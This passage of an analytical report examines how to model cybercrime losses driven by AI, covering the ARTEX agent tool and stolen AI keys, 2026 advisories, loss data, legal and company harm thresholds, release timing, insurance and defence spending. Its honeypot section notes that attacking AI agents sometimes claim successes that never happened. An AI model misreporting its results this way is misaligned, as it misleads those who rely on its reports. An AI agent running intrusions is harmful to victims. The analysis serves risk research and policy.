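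**Capability.** AISI's estimate that the time horizon doubled every eight months proved too slow. By April 2026, UK ministers were telling businesses that it doubled about every four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026). To isolate such an error, a modeller can rerun the old model with the capability that AI actually reached. In the earlier worked example, the projected loss was $1.48 billion with slow progress and $2.18 billion with fast progress. If progress was fast but the actual loss was $1.48 billion, the slow forecast would look perfect. The rerun would project $2.18 billion, which would show that the model had overestimated the effect of capability on losses or had missed a response by defenders.

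**Access.** Attackers have gained access to AI in ways that a risk model limited to safeguards and open-weight releases would leave out. Many of them use ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents probe a network for weaknesses. Its developers meant it for penetration testers, and it can connect to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which the agents looked for other people's credentials for commercial AI models, then used the stolen keys to run more searches at the owners' expense. An attempt that uses $230 worth of tokens would cost such an attacker almost nothing. Removing a tool may not end access to it. ARTEX's original code disappeared from GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition remained available.

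**Attack volume.** The simulated experts in SaferAI's study doubted that AI would greatly increase the number of attempts per attacker, partly because groups lacked the infrastructure. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that a China-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. SaferAI's baseline for a ransomware gang is 200 attempts a year. The finding doesn't refute the estimate, because the group is state-linked and not a ransomware gang, but it is a good reason to check the number of attempts before the model's other inputs.

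NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber agency, publishes incident counts and direct losses each quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, it recorded NZ$12.4 million in losses, more than double the previous quarter's figure, because of a few large fraudulent transfers. In the fourth quarter, incidents handled through its general process fell by 8% and losses fell to NZ$3.2 million. A modeller who assumed that losses change in proportion to incidents would have predicted about NZ$11.4 million, more than three times the actual figure.

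### What the attack figures for late 2026 show

In an advisory of 13 November, the FBI said that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. IBTimes UK reports that some intrusions took less than three hours to reach privileged access, and that one campaign against South Korean financial institutions stole personal data on about 67,000 people. If defenders take an average of 24 hours to respond, the race formula from the section on defence gives an attacker who needs three hours an 88% chance of finishing first. However, the FBI's three-hour figure describes only some intrusions, probably the fastest, so treating it as typical would overstate the attacker's chances.

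The NCSC reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, attackers often combine ARTEX-like tools with open models or illegally resold access, and mostly exploit default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October with limited human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

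Even a large jump in reported breaches might not be caused by AI. Suppose a privacy regulator usually receives 100 reports of unauthorised access a month and suddenly receives 500. Some of the increase may come from better detection, or from many companies reporting one breach at a shared supplier. Checking reports of breaches that AI can't cause, such as lost laptops, would help separate these explanations. If those reports had also risen fivefold, a change in reporting would be the likely cause.

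Several published figures count targeted organisations or installed tools rather than successful attacks. In one campaign, attackers compromised a backup service and then tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, but the FBI didn't say how many attempts succeeded. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and the company Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services running ARTEX or similar tools. These counts show how widely the tools have spread, not how many people attack with them, and some of the installations may belong to legitimate testers.

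The British agency's annual figures seem to show something different. The figures for the year to August 2026 come from ITPro, and those for the previous year come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

| NCSC figures | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents needing its support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

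These years ended before the rise that the NCSC reported in November, so they can't be used to check it. The fall in serious incidents is also doubtful. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), Horne said in April 2026 that the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had held fairly steady. That would be about 208 a year, rather than 80. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, and without knowing whether it did, a modeller can't assume that the drop is a real decline.

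These events only partly bear out the NCSC's own forecast of May 2025. Attacks did increase, but in its November statement the agency attributed the recent ones to weak passwords and poor configuration rather than unpatched software. Other data fit the forecast better. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a Verizon report in which attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. This doesn't prove that the number of such attacks grew, because their share would also rise if other types of breach became rarer.

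The 2026 evidence also supports the modellers' choice of scenarios, which are familiar crimes with larger numbers attached. So far, that appears to match what AI is doing. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), none of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks made a new class of attack possible.

### Why losses may not follow attacks

There is much less data on losses in 2026 than on attacks, and the most useful annual totals won't appear until 2027. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that 43% of businesses in the UK government's 2025/26 survey had identified a breach or attack, the same as a year earlier, while the figure for ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. NCC Group's *Cyber attack methods evolve in November despite attack volume plateauing* (2025) reports 583 ransomware attacks worldwide in November 2025, which can be compared with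 figures for late 2026. Underhill's *Coalition* (2026) reports the insurer Coalition's prediction that AI attacks could increase claims as email and payment fraud become more frequent.

Even reliable counts of attacks would not be enough to estimate losses. If AI tools mostly find servers with default passwords, the extra victims may be small organisations with little to steal. Suppose 1,000 attacks a year cost $1 million each, and AI adds another 1,000 that cost $100,000 each. The number of attacks doubles, but total losses rise by only 10%.

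Criminals also have to turn access into money. If AI triples a gang's break-ins from eight suitable firms a month to 24, but the gang can handle only ten ransom negotiations a month, it can extort just two more victims, an increase of 25%. To earn much more, it would also have to automate the negotiations or sell its spare access to others.

Losses can rise faster than attacks too. One compromised supplier may give attackers access to thousands of customers, as those who tried 2,250 organisations evidently hoped. Victims that rely heavily on automation may also take longer to recover. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a large retailer that used an AI platform for forecasting, stock and warehouse work. When a cyber-related outage hit the platform, the retailer's distribution centres went back to paper and sent out the wrong products.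 The insurer Allianz thinks the retailer's dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

### Establishing AI's part in an attack

A victim's records show which commands an intruder ran, but usually not whether a person or an AI system chose them. Great speed suggests an AI system, but ordinary scripts are also fast. Amazon had unusually direct evidence from its network of decoys, computers it sets up to attract attackers. Moses, on Amazon's security blog, reports that between 3 October and 5 November the decoys captured requests from AI agents that included the agents' working memory of their campaigns. Even so, Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agents were running on ARTEX, and it could not verify what they claimed to have achieved elsewhere. AI agents sometimes report successes that never happened, so a modeller who counted these claims as breaches could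 overestimate the success rate.

Even when an attacker is known to have used AI, the uplift, meaning how much more they achieved because of it, is still unknown. In early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries within six weeks. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), found that the attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords. Older scanning software can also find these weaknesses, so measuring the uplift requires estimating how many of the devices the same person would have compromised without AI.

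Losses that involve AI can be much larger than the losses it causes. If AI plays a part in 30% of losses, but two-thirds of those would have happened anyway, then $30 of every $100 lost involves AI and $10 is due to it. The baseline is therefore $90 and the uplift is 11%, far below the 30% that a count of AI-related crimes would suggest. The FBI's figure of $893 million for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025, which Hinton cites, likewise includes losses that would have happened without AI. It also leaves out victims who never complained or never realised that a machine had produced the caller's voice or the email.

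Trends in such counts can mislead as well. CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". A gang that makes 100 attacks every year and adopts AI in the second year may add 100 attacks to that category, even though its total has not changed.

Insurers investigate claims and know what they paid, but most can't yet track AI's role in those claims. Allianz found that they record most AI losses under other types of insurance, such as cyber, product liability, and directors' and officers' liability, which covers managers sued by investors. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet it isn't among the 20 largest categories in the claims data.

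Allianz divides AI losses into four types, of which only "AI-accelerated" losses match what a cyber risk model estimates. In these, AI increases the scale of a harmful activity such as fraud or hacking. The other types are harm from an AI system's own mistakes, losses in which AI is a major factor through governance or legal failures, and losses made worse by dependence on AI. Adding up all four types would include lawsuits against companies that exaggerated their use of AI to investors. A modeller would also miss most of the relevant cases by searching only for claims labelled "AI".

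### Why a 20% rise could go unnoticed

GovAI's baseline estimate of losses is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised losses by 20%, the increase would be $100 billion a year, a level of harm that some AI companies treat as a reason for extra safeguards. But the new total of $600 billion would still be well inside the interval, and Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete for anyone to detect such a rise directly.

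The width of that interval slightly overstates the difficulty of detecting a change. Much of it comes from assumptions, such as how to scale British losses to the world, whose errors would be the same in both years and would cancel out in a comparison. Repeating the same survey every year could therefore reveal a change even if the total remained uncertain.

Existing surveys are still too small to measure changes in average cost precisely. Of the 2,180 businesses in the UK survey that GovAI used, about 150 had suffered a harmful result. If the standard deviation of their costs were three times the average, which is modest for cyber losses, the 95% margin of error on the change in average cost between two such surveys would be about 70 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 20 points would take nearly 28,000 businesses in each survey, and the result still wouldn't show whether AI had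 caused the change.

Complaint figures have larger samples but other faults. The FBI received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, of which about 256,000 involved a loss. Victims usually report losses before banks or the police recover any of the money. Counts also change with coverage. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to suspected attacks, rose by 52% in the latest year, which alone could increase the number of alerts by half.

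Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. These signs don't measure losses in dollars, but each could reveal a change in a particular input long before the annual totals do.

### The most valuable missing evidence

The table lists the main gaps in order of their likely value to the models.

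| Missing evidence | Who could collect it | Input it would narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Cloud and security companies with decoy networks | Attempts per attacker, probability of success |
| AI's involvement in incidents | Investigators, insurers, AI developers | Uplift, share of attackers using AI |
| Attackers' costs | AI developers, police who seize criminals' computers | Number of attackers and attempts |
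| Success against defended networks | AISI, testing companies and organisations that volunteer | Probability of no effective response |
| Patching times | Software makers, companies that scan the internet | Exposure window |
| Comparable national loss surveys | National statistics offices | Baseline losses, damage per success |

Data on failed attempts is the first priority because records of successes alone can't show how much AI could improve the success rate. For example, if decoys reveal that each exposed server of a certain type receives 20 AI-run attempts a month, and investigators find that attackers broke into one in 1,000 real servers that month, then about one in 20,000 attempts succeeds. This method works for attacks that sweep the internet, but not for attackers who choose specific victims and never touch a decoy.

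Insurers could measure AI's involvement by asking about it on every cyber claim, with the answers "confirmed", "probable", "no sign" and "unknown". Without an "unknown" option, investigators who couldn't tell would probably record that there was no AI. Allianz is already building a system that classifies claims by cause across all its types of insurance. AI developers could add what they know about accounts they have banned, and match the dates and targets to reported incidents.

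The same accounts would show how many tokens attacks use, including failed ones. Police could learn from seized computers what criminals pay for stolen or resold access, which matters more than the list price if attackers rarely pay full price. These costs determine how small a company can be and still be worth a gang's attack.

Tests on defended networks would fill the largest gap in the evidence on success rates, but each test is expensive and covers only one organisation. A company could let testers run an AI attacker against its network without warning the security staff, then record whether the staff noticed the attack and how long they took to notice it. Companies that agree to this probably have better defences than most, so the results would need adjusting before anyone applied them to a typical firm.

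Patching times are easier to collect, because many products report their version to the maker when they check for updates. These times rank lower because they wouldn't help with the attacks of autumn 2026, which mostly relied on weak passwords and poor configuration.

National surveys would take longest to produce results and would reveal least about AI. They would mainly help replace the assumption that every country loses the same share of its output to cybercrime as Britain or the United States. To do that, statistics offices would have to ask the same questions, define incidents and costs the same way, and include enough large companies that one firm's bad year doesn't skew the national average.

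## What developers, regulators, insurers and defenders need from the models

Collecting that evidence will take years, and people have to make decisions about AI and cyber-attacks before then. How much the gaps matter depends on the decision. An insurer can lose money if it underestimates claims by 30%, while a security team choosing what to fix first can often tolerate estimates that are off by a factor of three.

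| User | Decision | Output needed | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards | Harm added by releasing now instead of later or not at all | 6–12 months |
| Regulator | Where to set a threshold that triggers legal duties | Probability that added harm passes a stated amount | Several years |
| Insurer | What to charge for a one-year policy | Expected claims, and the chance that many clients claim at once | 12–24 months |
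| Financial supervisor | Whether one attack could disrupt the financial system | Severe scenarios showing which institutions stop together, and for how long | Hours to weeks for the disruption, years for the rules |
| Security team | Which defences to buy | Loss avoided per dollar spent | The next budget |
| Test designer | Which skills to measure | The attack steps that most affect the loss | Until the best models pass the test |

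### Harm thresholds in law and company policy

Some companies and lawmakers have put a dollar amount on the harm they want to prevent. The table converts three such amounts into a percentage rise in cybercrime, using the $500 billion baseline from Lukosiute and colleagues and both ends of their 90% interval.

| Added harm per year | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
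|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 1% | 0.1% |

At $500 billion a year, cybercrime costs about $1 billion every 18 hours. If harm spread across many crimes counted towards a $1 billion threshold, almost any useful AI model might exceed it, and nobody could detect the extra $1 billion in the totals.

The $1 billion figure appears in *California SB 53* (2025), a law for large AI developers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The percentages in the table therefore don't apply directly to it. A thousand separate frauds of $1.1 million each would not meet the definition, but a worm as costly as NotPetya might, although most of the estimated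 $10 billion from NotPetya was lost revenue, which a court might not treat as lost property.

The incident must also be one of three kinds, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes that AI commits autonomously, and loss of control. The law might not cover a $2 billion attack in which a criminal gang used a model for one step, because people directed the crime. The law requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, but it does not ban models that pose them.

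The $100 billion figure is GovAI's interpretation of a looser phrase in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "hundreds of billions of dollars". Taken literally, that phrase means at least $200 billion, which is 40% of the baseline. The framework also doesn't make clear whether the combined harm from many smaller crimes would count, such as 200,000 extra attacks costing $1 million each. OpenAI tracks a danger only if people would feel the harm immediately or could not remedy it, which suggests a single disaster. But the reason it gives for its High cyber threshold is that AI could increase the volume of existing attacks.

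OpenAI uses a different amount in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers risks of more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so the company's two amounts differ by a factor of at least 200. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of cyber harm, but the framework's three cyber tiers describe only what a model can do and include no dollar amounts or probabilities.

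Other companies use different figures. Lukosiute and colleagues report that xAI uses $1 billion, and that Anthropic's original policy referred to hundreds of billions but a later version dropped the number.

The EU code requires more explicit risk modelling. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commits developers that sign it to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. They should also use risk modelling to design their tests, and update the analysis with what they learn after release. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often requires them to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. As quantitative models improve, this rule could make it hard for signatories to avoid using them.

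Developers don't have to sign the Code of Practice. They can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had powers to enforce the Act against them since August 2026. Signatories write their own safety frameworks, so two companies could arrive at the same risk estimate and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

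### Deciding whether to release a model

A developer needs to know the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm that would not happen if it held the model back. In this illustrative example, releasing a model adds $24 billion a year to cybercrime losses, or $2 billion a month. Another company will publish an equally capable open-weight model five months later. The marginal harm is:

**$24 billion × 5 ÷ 12 = $10 billion**

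The calculation assumes that attackers use the released model immediately, that they would do just as well with the open-weight one, and that the first release doesn't affect when the second one happens. It also assumes that defenders would not use the five months to prepare. Changing these assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

- **The lag.** If the open-weight model might arrive after anything from three to ten months, the marginal harm is between $6 billion and $20 billion.
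- **Adoption.** If half of attackers take more than six months to adopt a new model, the release adds only $2.4 billion in the first five months and $6.6 billion in the first year. But the total still approaches $10 billion eventually, because attackers would have been equally slow to adopt the open-weight model.
- **Safeguards.** If safeguards on the released model prevent 90% of the harm, the marginal harm falls to $1 billion. But suppose that rivals train on the model's outputs and publish their own a month sooner. The marginal harm is then $2.8 billion, and $2 billion of that comes from the lost month.

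Halstead and Righetti argue that developers should count harm over only 6 to 12 months when they set thresholds for misuse. They estimate that open models are about six months behind the best ones, and attackers can switch to open models once those catch up. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to six, and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing as the year before. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to between about $6 million and $31 million a year later. Developers too small for regulation to apply could then build a similar model, so safeguards on the original would prevent less harm.

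This argument applies to a company acting alone, but a regulator whose rules cover every developer can't assume that a rival will release the model anyway. Suppose five companies plan to release equally capable models a month apart, and the open-weight model follows in the fifth month. If only the first company holds back, it prevents one month of harm, or $2 billion. If only one of the others holds back, it prevents none. But if all five wait, they prevent $10 billion of harm, even though each could truthfully have reported that its own release added little risk.

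OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A risk model could test whether the overall risk would meaningfully increase, which otherwise depends on the company's judgement.

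The computing power and time that developers use on precautions, such as those OpenAI took with GPT-6 Astra, are easier to measure than the benefit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI had also paused one type of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. The announcement doesn't estimate the harm prevented, so readers can't judge whether the precautions were excessive or too weak.

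### Setting a threshold with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, object that most company thresholds rest on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence linking them to harm. Amazon's threshold, for example, is "material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The AI company Magic is more exact. One of its conditions is that a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find zero-days. But a tenfold fall in that cost doesn't show how much losses would rise.

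The Berkeley researchers want thresholds that mark where a tolerable risk becomes intolerable, and numbers that let people see a threshold approaching. They propose using a Bayesian network to combine test results with evidence about attackers, defences and actual harm. In their phishing case study, the evidence covers how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI can personalise them, how much of the operation it can automate, and how well countermeasures work. They don't choose a final threshold.

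An invented example shows how this could work. A regulator requires extra safeguards if there is at least a 10% chance that a model will add $1 billion a year to phishing losses. Analysts start with a probability of 5%. The model then passes a test of writing personalised messages. The analysts would expect a pass from 60% of models that add this much harm and 10% of models that don't, so the new probability is:

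**0.05 × 0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%**

Six months after the safeguards take effect, successful phishing has not increased. The analysts think there was a 20% chance of this if the model was adding $1 billion a year, and an 80% chance if it wasn't. The probability that the model is adding that much falls to 7%, so the regulator can relax the requirement. Under a threshold based only on the test, the requirement would have stayed in force because the model can still write the phishing messages.

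The example also shows a weakness, since a single estimate can determine whether the legal duty applies. If the analysts had expected 30% of less harmful models to pass the test, instead of 10%, the first result would have raised the probability only to 9.5%, and the duty would never have applied. A regulator using this method would have to decide who supplies such estimates and how a company can challenge them.

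AI developers most often use capability thresholds, which are simpler than risk thresholds. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, accepts that risk thresholds measure risk most directly, but considers them hard to use reliably because future risks are uncertain. The forum concedes that words such as "significant" in capability thresholds leave companies to judge how much uplift is acceptable. It also leaves open how to weigh small gains for many novices against a large gain for one attacker.

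Lukosiute and colleagues suggest a compromise for accumulated crime. Researchers would choose attacks that represent the main types of cybercrime and weight each by its share of losses. A permanent panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then review test results, real incidents and other signs of AI use, and judge whether AI had raised losses from a type of crime by, say, 20%. This would be less precise than a formula, but it wouldn't require anyone to detect a 20% rise in worldwide totals.

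### Pricing a policy and protecting the financial system

An insurer selling a one-year policy needs to estimate the expected claims to set a price, and the chance of many simultaneous claims to decide how much capital to hold. If it sells these policies throughout 2027, it covers attacks until the end of 2028, so its estimates need to extend that far.

Suppose AI raises expected monthly claims by 5% of today's level every month. Claims will then average 30% above today's level over a 12-month policy sold today, and 90% above it over one sold a year from now. An insurer that kept the same price all year would undercharge its last customers far more than its first, so it needs a projection for each month, not just an annual total.

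The insurer also needs to know which losses its policies cover. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a study in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND examined insurers' official filings. Some insurers exclude losses involving AI and some explicitly cover them, but the largest group does neither. Those insurers' customers may be covered, but disputes are more likely.

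An insurer therefore has to work out how much of a risk model's estimated losses its policies would cover. If AI adds $10 million to clients' losses, of which $4 million is clearly covered, $2 million is clearly excluded and $4 million has an even chance of being covered, the insurer should expect to pay $6 million, plus legal costs. The RAND researchers also describe ways AI could cause losses for many clients at once. One attack might work on many AI systems, many companies might depend on the same AI model, or a court ruling might make a common use of AI unlawful. Models of AI-assisted attackers mainly cover a different category in the study, where AI makes existing cyber-attacks more effective.

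Financial supervisors, who oversee banks and payment systems, worry less about average losses than about many institutions failing at the same time. A bank may invest too little in preventing this. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that finding and disclosing a flaw may benefit the whole system more than the company that pays for it. Suppose repairing a shared supplier's software costs $1 million and saves each of ten banks an expected $300,000. No bank would pay for the repair alone, although together they would save an expected $3 million. A model of one bank's losses would miss this combined saving, so the supervisor needs a model that includes shared suppliers.

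Aldasoro and colleagues recommend exercises in which attackers compromise third-party software and move faster than in the past. They also want regulators to develop methods for designing extreme scenarios that include AI-enabled attacks. Old scenarios may be too easy. In their data, the number of critical software flaws published each day averaged about 10 from 2022 to 2025 and almost 20 after 1 April 2026, although growth in the software industry and in security research also affects the count.

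For these exercises, a plausible sequence of failures matters more than an exact probability. If a payment system would take four days to recover and banks can manage without it for only two, the supervisor has found a problem whether the annual chance of such an outage is one in 50 or one in 500. The probability matters more when the supervisor has to decide how much banks should spend on fixing the problem.

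### Choosing what to defend and what to test

A security team with a limited budget needs to know which defence would prevent the most loss per dollar. A hypothetical firm has a 5% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $800,000, so its expected annual loss is $40,000. Stronger login checks would cost $5,000 a year and reduce this loss by 40%, while round-the-clock monitoring would cost $15,000 a year and reduce it by 50%.

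| | Saving if the expected loss is $40,000 | Saving if it is really $13,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Login checks, costing $5,000 | $16,000 | $5,300 |
| Monitoring, costing $15,000 | $20,000 | $6,700 |

The login checks save more per dollar in both cases, so they rank above monitoring even if the estimated total loss is off by a factor of three. But monitoring would cost more than twice what it saves if the lower figure is right, so that error could change the decision to buy it. The ranking can also change if the error affects only one defence. If stolen passwords are a much less common way into the firm than assumed in the model, and the login checks reduce losses by only 13%, monitoring saves more per dollar.

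Test designers also need a ranking of attack steps by how difficult they are for attackers. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to find the steps that hold attackers back and check whether AI removes those obstacles. In the first section's ransomware example, criminals usually failed to get in but rarely failed to encrypt the files, so testing whether AI helps with entry would be much more informative than testing whether it helps with encryption.

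A useful test result also has to fit into the risk model. The modeller has to guess what a score of 70% on a set of exercises means for attackers. Halstead and Righetti's condition, that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to build an elite exploit within three months, gives the modeller a number to use directly. Testing that condition requires a slow and expensive trial, which makes sense only if the result could change a decision. If a developer would apply the same safeguards whether the answer was 5% or 50%, the money would be better spent on another test.

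According to the Frontier Model Forum, company thresholds focus on attackers with little skill and generally don't cover the most skilled and best-resourced groups. Tests designed around those thresholds may reveal little about espionage by major states.

### Whether present estimates are good enough

SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. Their human and AI-generated estimates sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten, which supports this advice. If the $24 billion in the release example were uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the marginal harm could be from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range that covers every threshold in this section's first conversion table.

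Uncertain numbers are also easy to manipulate. A company that wants to release its model could assume a three-month lag and report a marginal harm of $6 billion, while an opponent could assume ten months and report $20 billion, and both lags would be defensible. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing their assumptions before they see the test results, or by letting an outside body choose them.

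The main reply is that refusing to estimate doesn't remove the uncertainty. A company that releases a model without calculating the harm has still judged the harm acceptable, and its unstated estimate is no more likely to be accurate than an explicit one. Halstead and Righetti want readers to treat their figures as order-of-magnitude guides. They argue that explicit estimates, even very uncertain ones, usefully complement judgement and are better than intuition alone. Other people can also check a written estimate for mistakes, which they can't do with an executive's private impression.

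This is a good argument for making estimates, but not for basing every decision on them alone. People can trust a published number more than they should, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study. The nuclear regulator then adopted a rule of using such estimates mainly to compare options, which suits cyber models too.

How far an estimate is from a threshold also matters. Suppose the true harm has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the estimate, and the uncertainty is lognormal. If the estimate is a third of the threshold, the true harm still has a 22% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the estimate is a thirtieth of the threshold, the chance is less than 1%. A rough risk model can therefore support a decision when the estimate is far from the threshold, but it can't show that an AI model is safe when the estimate is just below it.

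Rough numbers are also more acceptable when people can correct a mistake. An insurer can raise its prices at renewal, and a security team can move money to another defence next year. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release, but it can't recall an open-weight model that attackers have already downloaded. Releasing a model's weights therefore needs a much larger margin for error.
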